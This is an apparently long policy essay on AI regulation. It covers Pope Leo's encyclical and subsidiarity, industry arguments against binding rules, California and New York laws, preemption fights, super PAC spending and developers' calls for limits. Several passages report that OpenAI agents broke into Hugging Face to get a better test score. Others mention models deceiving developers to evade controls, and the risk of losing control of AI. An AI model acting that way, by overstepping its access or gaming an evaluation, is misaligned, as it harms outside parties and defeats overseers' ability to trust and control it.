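Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the level closest to those affected, with higher levels supporting lower ones rather than replacing them. Pope Pius XI gave it its classic form in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), when fascist and communist governments were absorbing unions, schools and charities. The principle limits the state but also requires it to act when lower levels cannot. A school district cannot test whether a frontier model would help a pupil build a weapon, so a national agency should. But the agency should not decide how each teacher uses AI, because the district is the one that knows its pupils.

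Leo applies the principle to companies in paragraphs 68 to 72. In the digital world, he writes, "the highest level is not the State" but the large economic and technological actors that hold practical power over everyday life. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, otherwise quite critical, calls this a "shrewd observation". If developers are the highest level, they must not impose their decisions on families, schools and local businesses without explanation. The state may then have to step in to protect the levels below.

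ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026) that the Church has traditionally used subsidiarity to limit the state, not private companies. It quotes Leo's own statement that the state should let individuals and families act freely rather than absorb them, but it omits the end of his sentence, "as far as possible, without harming the common good". It also cites John Paul II's *Centesimus Annus* (1991), which asks the state to create favorable conditions for economic activity. In the same passage, however, John Paul also asks the state, under the principle of solidarity, to defend the weakest and limit the freedom of those who set working conditions. The tradition therefore allows the state to restrain private power.

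The think tank also argues on factual grounds that AI is not a monopoly, since OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have all grown alongside much larger companies. This is a fair correction to Leo's phrase "the new monopolies of AI", but a weaker reply to his complaint about power, because a choice between five developers does not protect a person who uses none of them. The think tank adds that it is too soon to know whether markets will fail, whereas *Rerum Novarum* responded to more than a century of industrial change. But that delay did not help the children who worked in mills in the 1820s.

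Subsidiarity raises more doubts about international rules, which Leo supports. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo's Message in Magnifica Humanitas* warns that centralized global regulation would almost surely become a tool of the powerful. An article for the Mises Institute, a libertarian organization, concludes that nobody, including legislators, should ever write the rules for everyone else. Taken literally, that would rule out laws against theft. The Daily Signal's narrower warning is sound, and subsidiarity suggests limiting global rules to problems no country can handle alone, such as a rogue AI or an engineered disease, which would cross borders. Countries can each decide whether a chatbot may give legal advice, so a global body that decided it for them would violate the principle.

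### Displaced workers and poor countries

Leo's argument gives particular weight to people who may lose out from AI even if it works as intended, whereas arguments based on extinction apply equally to workers and investors.

Suppose a company employs 1,000 people in a call center at $40,000 a year and replaces them with an AI system that costs $10 million a year. It saves $30 million a year. If the workers all find new jobs at $25,000, they lose a total of $15 million a year. The company could cover their entire loss and still be $15 million better off, so an economist who looks only at the total would call the change an improvement even if the company paid them nothing. Leo would disagree, because he holds that justice should shape economic activity from the beginning, not merely redistribute money afterwards. According to *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing* (Abbott, 2026), his proposals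 include support for retraining, protection of employment, a say for workers in decisions about production, and a tax system in which people with more resources pay more.

Abbott, a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, admires these aims but thinks the means could defeat them. If a company must compensate everyone it later replaces, hiring becomes riskier, and the company will first turn away the young, the disabled and those without credentials. Cheap AI could also give poor families the tutoring and legal information that rich families already buy. Following the Catholic historian Thomas Woods, Abbott argues more broadly that doctrine can establish that the poor deserve concern but not whether a particular law will help them.

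That is right, so Leo's moral case cannot settle whether a rule is proportionate, which is the last step of the five-step argument. The government could still help the call center workers by paying for their retraining out of general taxation, which would not make any particular person more expensive to hire. Abbott would answer that taxes discourage investment too, so the size of the program matters. But a rule that gives workers notice and a hearing before a company automates their jobs costs much less than a ban on replacing them.

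Haggstrom shares Leo's distrust of big technology companies but challenges his emphasis on jobs, complaining in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* that the pope never properly asks whether society should still revolve around wage labor once machines can free people from it. If people's worth does not depend on what they produce, it is not obvious why losing a job should threaten their dignity. The Church answers that work also lets people grow, form relationships and contribute to others' lives. But raising children or running a choir can do that too, and many paid jobs do it badly. Leo's premises give clearer support to a duty to see that displaced people have an income, a voice and something worthwhile to do than to a duty to preserve their jobs.

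The duty to poor countries follows from solidarity, which Leo discusses in paragraphs 73 to 76. In Catholic teaching, solidarity is a commitment to the good of all people, in every country, because they depend on one another. Leo points to the low wages of workers in Africa who label training data for developers. These workers help build models they may never be able to afford, and their governments may have little influence over an American company. If the goods of AI partly belong to these workers, rich countries owe them more than safety. Those countries might require developers to ensure that their contractors pay fairly, or help pay for access to medical and educational tools.

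Abbott doubts that a lack of regulation keeps countries poor, and blames their poverty largely on corruption, insecure property rights and arbitrary rules. These causes matter and are a reason to choose the form of help carefully, but they do not excuse a developer that underpays its contractors.

### Other religious statements

Sixteen months before the encyclical, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI approved by Pope Francis. It also starts from dignity, and paragraph 34 says that unborn children, unconscious people and older people who are suffering have as much dignity as anyone. The note is often firmer than the encyclical about particular uses of AI. It says that doctors must never delegate treatment decisions to AI, that no machine should choose to kill a human being, and that nobody should misrepresent an AI as a person. Paragraph 46 adds that regulatory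 frameworks should hold every legal entity accountable for its use of AI.

The note and the encyclical place corporations at different levels in their treatment of subsidiarity. Paragraph 110 of the note lists corporations between civil society and governments, among those who should work "at their proper levels". In the encyclical, Leo places the largest corporations at the highest level. This makes his argument for restraining them much stronger, since a body at that level has the most power to crowd out the rest.

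The note also discusses a danger that Leo leaves out. It says in paragraph 101 that some researchers fear AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that this demands serious attention. But the next paragraph calls the misuse of AI by malicious people the "more immediate and pressing concern" and treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass human intelligence, as hypothetical. The contrast with the encyclical is therefore less sharp than Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* suggests in finding the encyclical soft by comparison.

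Religious leaders outside the Catholic Church have also asked for oversight. In February 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life held a conference that produced the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which executives from IBM and Microsoft signed. The Rome Call is only a voluntary commitment, but it urged "new forms of regulation" to promote transparency and compliance with ethical principles. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions did so in Hiroshima in 2024. People with very different ideas about God can therefore agree on principles such as transparency and accountability.

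American evangelicals took a more guarded view of the state in a 2019 statement of principles organized by the Southern Baptists' public policy arm. They affirmed that governments exist partly to protect people from harm, but they wanted the public to help shape AI policy and did not want to leave the norms to developers or governments. They too believe that God created people in his image, which suggests that this belief alone does not determine how much power a regulator should have.

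### Which rules, which body and which threshold

Leo asks for "adequate regulatory tools" but endorses no specific proposal. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, told Field that the encyclical was "more of a call to arms than a specific set of marching orders". Leo's demand for independent oversight fits compulsory testing and disclosure fairly well. The encyclical gives much less guidance on liability, and someone who accepted every paragraph could still support or oppose requiring a license to train frontier models.

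Leo also does not say who should regulate AI. He mentions both states and the international level, and subsidiarity gives no basis for choosing between them until someone shows which can do the job. The day after signing the encyclical, he created a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions (*Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, 2026), but the commission has no authority over any developer.

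He also gives no threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a level of risk, at which stricter duties would begin. A threshold could answer one of Abbott's main objections, that complex rules entrench large companies because they can afford lawyers and a startup or a parish cannot. Rules that apply only to the largest developers, like those in California's SB 53, would impose no duties on a parish.

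A pope has good reason to leave the details open. He has no special knowledge of audits or computing thresholds, and a rule he wrote into an encyclical in May would have been hard to revise after the Hugging Face breach in July. Some people still think this vagueness is a serious fault. *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age* (Cusack, 2026) reports that the New York Times called the encyclical "disappointingly mild", while Forbes found in it a warning of moral and social collapse.

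### Superintelligence, companionship and the Church's record

The most common criticism from AI researchers is that Leo does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, told Field that he wished the pope had taken the possibility more seriously. The policy analyst Dean Ball said the encyclical dodges the question by denying that AI "really thinks" or "really learns". Sister Susan Francois, a leader of a Catholic religious order, replied that the encyclical is not about AI but about "protecting the human person in the age of AI".

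Her reply explains the choice of subject, but human extinction would mean the death of everyone Leo wants to protect. Safety also doesn't depend on whether AI really thinks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did the same damage whether or not they understood what they were doing. Someone mainly worried about losing control of AI can accept Leo's account of why people matter, but will need the arguments from risk and precaution to explain the danger.

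Catholic critics have also called the encyclical socialist or modernist. Peter (2026), in *Hot Takes on Pope Leo and AI*, scolds those who did so before reading it and points out that Leo grounds his social doctrine in the mystery of God. The charge of socialism is hard to sustain, since even Abbott grants that Leo sees value in private enterprise. In the National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* (2026), Catholics who work on AI praised Leo's use of subsidiarity, solidarity and the common good.

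The critic in First Things objects more specifically to Leo's remark that artificial imitations of advice, friendship and even love can be "at times genuinely helpful". The critic finds the remark incredibly damaging, given that chatbots have drawn users into emotional dependence, psychosis and suicide, and thinks Leo gave too much attention to familiar concerns of the political left, such as data centers and bias. Leo's remark could well be true of a shy person who rehearses a hard conversation with a chatbot. But the danger is serious, and *Antiqua et Nova* gives a better basis for a rule. It calls using AI to deceive people in their relationships immoral, and warns that children who get used to chatbots may come to treat people in the same transactional way. A law could require chatbots to identify themselves as machines and forbid companies to design them to foster dependence in children.

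Others question the Church's standing to lecture anyone on accountability. *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures* (2026), from the Jesuit magazine *America*, argues that Leo is right to speak, but that the sexual abuse crisis silenced an important moral voice and the Church must keep reforming itself to protect its credibility. The Church's record does not make Leo's arguments false, and it supports one of his conclusions. For decades, bishops who professed the highest ethical standards investigated their own priests in private and moved many of them to new parishes. It took prosecutors, journalists and courts, none of whom answered to the bishops, to bring much of the abuse to light.

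## The industry's case and campaign against binding rules

Few AI companies say that nobody should check their work. Most of the industry's opposition is to particular binding rules, and many of its reasons are practical ones that a believer in the moral case for regulation could share. Two familiar ones, that slowing down would help China and that patients would die waiting for cures, are about delay. The others are about how well the law would work:

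| Argument | Step of the five-step argument that it denies | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written now will fit the technology badly | The rules are proportionate | Economic, and prudential if bad rules cost a country its lead |
| Differing state laws cost too much | The duty falls on each state, and its rules are proportionate | Economic, with a moral point about who may govern whom |
| Fixed costs favor large companies | The rules are proportionate | Economic, with a moral point about fairness |
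| The law should cover harmful uses, not the making of models | The duty requires binding rules on developers | Mostly moral, because it is about who deserves the blame |
| Existing law is enough | The duty requires new binding rules | Mostly economic |

A company can make all five arguments and still accept that advanced AI is dangerous and that somebody must do something about it.

### Rules that age badly

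A statute has to define which models it covers, and legislators tend to choose something easy to measure, such as the number of calculations used to train a model. That number may stop being a good guide to danger. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. A law that applied only above 10²⁶ would then miss models as capable as those that worried legislators when they wrote it.

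*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology written soon after computers beat champions at Go and poker, argued early on against regulating AI as a field. It cited a Stanford panel's view that AI has no clear definition and that its risks differ greatly from one area to another. It also warned that holding back research would seriously harm people, since AI was already helping to detect cancer and prevent plane crashes. But it supported limits on specific uses, above all a pause on autonomous weapons.

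Events since then have weakened the arguments on both sides of that debate. A general AI law passed then would probably have dealt with driverless cars and game-playing programs, and would be little help with today's models. But the essay also held that machines "have no goals or motivations of their own" and that loss of control was too speculative to justify any limits on research. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face to get a better test score.

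The argument is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes and to review the statutes often. California asks a state agency to recommend changes to the definitions in its frontier AI law every year, though the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The argument is a weaker reason to have no law, because a duty to report serious accidents doesn't depend much on how the models work.

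### One model and many state laws

Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, wants a single set of national rules instead of differing state ones. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that President Trump has also pushed for a federal framework that would override "cumbersome" state laws.

The complaint is partly about cost. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company needs lawyers who know both laws and might one day need lawyers who know the laws of all fifty states. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. It would have a much worse problem if one state required it to publish something that another state required it to keep secret.

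A better argument concerns legitimacy. A developer cannot sensibly train one model for California and another for Ohio, so the strictest large state may end up making the rule for everyone, including people who did not elect its legislature. Anyone who objects to developers making decisions for people who never chose them should take this argument seriously.

Both complaints are reasons for a good national law, but not for eliminating the state laws without replacing them. That would leave people in Ohio with no more say than before and people in California with less. Subsidiarity also gives Congress a reason to do the states' job better, but not to leave it undone. It is harder to judge a national law that is weaker than California's but applies everywhere. Californians would lose some protection and everyone else would gain some, which isn't obviously a bad trade.

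### What compliance costs a small company

The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz often argue on behalf of what they call "little tech", meaning startups. Much of the cost of obeying a law is the same for a company of any size, because each one needs lawyers, safety staff and an auditor. Suppose these cost $5 million a year and that every company makes a 10% profit before paying for them:

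| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Cost of compliance | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.025% | 25% |
| Profit after the law | $1.995 billion | a loss of $3 million |

The large company would hardly notice, but the small one would have to close, find more investors or sell itself, quite possibly to the large one. A law meant to restrain powerful companies could leave them with fewer competitors. This should bother people who want regulation because they distrust concentrated power.

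A threshold solves most of this problem. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The small company in the table would be exempt from these duties. If compliance cost $5 million, it would take at most 1% of any covered company's revenue. For the burden to reach 25%, compliance would have to cost at least $125 million a year, which is hard to imagine for a law that mainly requires companies to publish documents.

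Thresholds can also discourage growth. A company with a 10% profit margin that crossed the $500 million threshold would need another $50 million in revenue to earn back the $5 million. That might tempt a slow-growing company to stay just below the threshold, but probably not an AI developer whose revenue doubles every year.

The gaps in coverage matter more. A new laboratory with no revenue can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model. Under SB 53 it would have to report serious incidents and publish some basic information about any model it released, but it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The computing threshold also misses efficient models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivaled leading American models when it came out in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion pieces of text with 37 billion parameters active at a time.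 At the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each piece of text, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or a thirtieth of California's threshold.

Lower thresholds would close these gaps but bring small companies back under the rules. A government that wanted to regulate a small company with a dangerous model could pay for the testing itself. The company would still lose some time, but taxpayers would pay the fixed cost.

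### Uses or models

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's main AI research group, compares a model to an electric motor. The same motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so he thinks the law should regulate what people do with a model. The moral argument is that blame belongs to whoever chooses to do harm, just as we punish a burglar and not the company that made the crowbar. The approach is also practical, because officials who regulate medicine or aviation already know what can go wrong in their fields.

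This works well when a user makes a choice. It works badly for the Hugging Face breach, in which no customer had used the models and no human chose the target. It also does nothing about thieves who copy a model before its release. And if a model could help an amateur make a deadly virus, punishing the amateur afterwards would be little comfort. The law usually regulates both users and makers. For example, it licenses drivers and requires carmakers to fit working brakes.

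The argument also conflicts with the one about fixed costs. With thresholds like California's, a rule on making models applies to a handful of rich companies. A rule on using AI to screen job applicants could apply to every employer that does so and every startup that sells the software. People who worry about the burden on small businesses have some reason to prefer rules on models.

### Whether existing law is enough

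Opponents of new rules, including Andreessen Horowitz, point out that laws on fraud, discrimination and negligence have no exception for AI. These laws apply to everyone, and judges have spent generations interpreting them. A new statute might mostly repeat them while adding to companies' paperwork.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits show that this is partly right, since the plaintiffs in those 38 cases did not need an AI statute to sue. But they could sue only after people had died, and judges may take years to decide whether OpenAI owed the victims anything.

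Existing law fits the Hugging Face breach less well. The main American hacking statute mostly covers people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. A negligence claim might succeed, but a court would have to decide how careful a company must be with an agent that behaves in ways nobody expected. The general laws also don't require a developer to disclose a dangerous test result before somebody gets hurt. The argument for relying on existing law is strongest for familiar wrongs with an identifiable culprit, and it does little to address cases where outsiders don't know what is going on.

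### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

The first big fight over these arguments was in California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

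Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, which is the argument about uses. His second objection, which is a reason for a broader law, was that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended making developers more transparent. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, roughly followed that advice. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, while Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as already complying if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal safety agreement. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

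New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change in a single year. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the industry objected, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to California's law and signed it in December.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | RAISE Act (signed in 2025, as amended) |
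|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plan, reasonable care, shutdown ability, yearly audits | Published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Published safety plan, incident reports |
| Could it stop a release? | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | No | No, although the first version could |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

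The opposition did not prevent regulation in either state, but it helped turn laws that could have stopped a dangerous release into laws about disclosure. That might satisfy people who think the public mainly lacks information, but people who think developers impose an intolerable risk of death would object that companies can continue to impose it as long as they disclose it.

Even the disclosure requirement has gaps. California requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. Without death or injury, developers must report such an incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could probably have disputed at length whether the breach met that test.

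### Europe postpones its rules on uses

The European Union's AI Act regulates both AI models and their uses. For "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, it requires companies to manage risks, keep records and have a person oversee the system. Those duties were set to begin on August 2, 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act.

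They got much of what they wanted. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, days before the deadline, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The EU had a respectable reason for the delay. The bodies writing the technical standards were late, so companies could not tell exactly what they had to do, which makes the argument about badly fitting rules hard to rebut in this case.

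Europe delayed its rules on uses of AI, the kind that Ng and others recommend, but not the Act's main duties on developers of general-purpose models. People who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system will wait longer for protection, while the number of systems making such decisions keeps growing.

### The drive to override state laws

Once states began to pass laws, much of the industry turned to preemption, in which a national law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. A 2025 budget bill from the House of Representatives included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The ban's backers soon signaled that they would try again (Brennan Center, 2025). An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill failed that December.

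Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organization, has contested every federal move toward preemption since then. EPIC has a strong case on the main constitutional point. Congress can override state law with a statute, but a president can only use an executive order to tell officials to sue, and judges decide whether the state law stands.

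The most serious attempt at a bargain came on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, the leading developers would have had to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That was more than California or New York required. But a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

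The companies disagreed among themselves. Anthropic told Congress on June 10 not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). At the time, Trump was urging Congress to override the states.

### Money in the midterms

Both camps also spent money to elect legislators who shared their views, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its stated mission is to "oppose policies that stifle innovation" or help China, and to oppose the people who support those policies (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Public First began a few months later to counter it.

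Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the network's spending on candidates at $37.6 million. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC* give figures for Public First's Democratic and Republican arms that total about $26.4 million by December 1.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light rules and one national law that overrides the states | Stronger safeguards, with states free to act until a good federal law exists |
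| Best-known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($20 million to a related nonprofit) and some of its employees |
| Spending on federal candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

Four people supplied more than 90% of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's super PACs raised. The groups' own totals are larger and harder to check. According to NOTUS (2026), Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports only $50.1 million in the super PAC's federal filings for that year. Public First's nonprofit says it has raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First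 Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Neither side's nonprofit has to name its donors.

Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given the Public First nonprofit millions on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work frees its remaining money for campaigns. The nonprofit supplied about 80% of what the network's two party arms had raised by the end of September.

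Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and their leading figures to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. In addition to these sums, Meta alone reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Companies do not have to divide their lobbying figures by subject, so it is unknown how much of Meta's spending concerned AI.

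The money bought surprisingly little. Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June to Micah Lasher. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, which weakens any claim by Leading the Future that the loss is a warning to other legislators. Lasher was also the favorite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2026), so Bores might well have lost without the spending against him.

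In the general election, the group mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan reported that she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

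The 2026 midterm results show that opposing AI rules no longer looks like a safe way to win a close election, but they were not a vote for frontier AI regulation. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) describes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either AI camp supported lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, but someone can vote against a data center because of noise and electricity bills without having any opinion about whether a developer should need a license.

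### Why Congress has passed no law

By early December Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law, partly because of timing. Developers' warnings became urgent in September, when few working days remained before the election, and CNBC had already judged that legislation was unlikely to pass in 2026.

The larger obstacle is that almost every proposal ties federal standards to preemption. Many Republicans and much of the industry want to override state laws and will accept some federal rules in exchange. Many Democrats want federal rules but will not give up state laws for weak federal ones. A bill generally needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, so neither group can pass its preferred version alone, and Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' September warnings as running into "political intransigence".

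Both sides also had reasons to wait. Democrats will have more votes in January, and the voluntary Accord lets the White House say it has done something.

It is hard to tell how much the industry's money contributed. The Senate's 99–1 vote shows that companies cannot simply buy the law they want. But blocking a bill is easier than passing one, and a legislator who saw $8 million spent on attacks against Bores may have decided to work on other issues. Deadlock has not given Leading the Future what it wants either, since the state laws stay in place as long as Congress does nothing. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that it was important to settle the rules "now and urgently".

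If governments have a defeasible duty to regulate, a real disagreement about preemption may excuse Congress for not passing a complete framework, but it is a poor excuse for passing nothing. Congress could require developers to report serious accidents and protect their model weights without deciding what states may do. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

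## Developers' calls for regulation and how much weight they deserve

One part of the AI industry spent millions to defeat supporters of binding rules, but on November 30, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked, within hours of one another, for limits on their own work. VandeHei and Allen's headline had them begging, "Stop us, please!" Supporters of regulation tend to treat such statements as confessions, while opponents suspect a plot against smaller rivals. Some of the leaders wanted a law, but others wanted only an agreement among companies.

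### From a licensing agency to a speed limit

The best-known early request came on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He warned that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and revoke the licenses of developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and said the rules should spare small companies and researchers.

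Anthropic's leaders came to ask for strict rules more gradually. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained that he had previously supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have missed the real ones. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview helped change his mind. He now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. Under his proposal, outside experts would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, with protections against political favoritism.

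In September, Amodei argued that developers also had to slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because of the Hugging Face breach. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he wrote that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. In the first step of his three-step plan, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

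The November essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains most of them in detail:

| Principle | What the law would require | Whom it would probably burden most |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Smaller developers, since much of the cost is fixed |
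| Testing and auditing | An agency or licensed experts test models, and the government can block a release or a training run | Whoever has a model that fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company, as bank examiners do | Companies that now keep outsiders away |
| Speed limit | Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next | Companies that rely most on AI to do their research |
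| Pacing | An agency stops models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Whoever reaches the threshold first |

The speed limit is the most unusual of these. If a developer finishes a new model every 180 days, a legally required 90-day wait would let each model help build its successor for only half of that time. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, which would leave 166 of the 180 days. Anthropic therefore gives up far less voluntarily than it would under the law.

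OpenAI took a different approach on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much more capable than people AI may become. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future. They worried that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned, which is similar to the complaint Pettit's slave has about his kind master.

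That day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that week that "there is no path forward without regulation."

| Speaker | Moral reason | What he requested | Law or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | The technology could do great harm | A licensing agency, safety standards and audits | Law |
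| Amodei, June 2026 | Unsafe models, like unsafe aircraft, could kill many people | Compulsory tests and a power to block releases | Law |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Safety work needs time to keep up | Evaluators, a common pace and talks with rival governments | Some of each |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Developers can make the risk much smaller, but not all of them will choose to | The five principles | Law |
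| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | People must keep control of their future | Limits on capability relative to people | Agreement among companies |
| Hassabis, November 2026 | Humans must always control AI | A global pact | Agreement among governments |
| Suleyman, December 2026 | None in the remark quoted | "Regulation", without details | Law, presumably |

Parekh points out that OpenAI's leaders named no role for government and no means of enforcement. An agreement like theirs could work if developers are in an assurance game, but probably not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a private agreement might need the state's help, because antitrust law restricts deals in which competitors agree to produce less. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

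### Warnings from employees

Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah gave a reason for outside control in May, at the Vatican's presentation of the pope's encyclical. He said every frontier lab works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). These include the need to make money and stay at the front of research, international rivalry, and pride and ambition. He asked for well-informed critics outside the companies but did not call for a law. Still, if sincere people cannot be sure of resisting these pressures, a safety committee of their colleagues may not resist them either.

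Other employees have been blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger shared that fear but stayed. According to VandeHei and Allen, by late November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

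Developers who call for regulation have seen models that outsiders have not, and several had reasons to keep quiet. Coxon gave up a job, and an employee who owns shares may lose money if the public takes a warning seriously. But people who already fear AI are probably more likely to work on AI safety, so their views are not a fair sample of what experts think. Anonymous employees are also hard to question. The developers' testimony is good evidence that alarm inside the companies is real and widespread. It is weaker evidence for any particular probability of disaster, and it doesn't settle what a law should contain.

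### Bootleggers and Baptists

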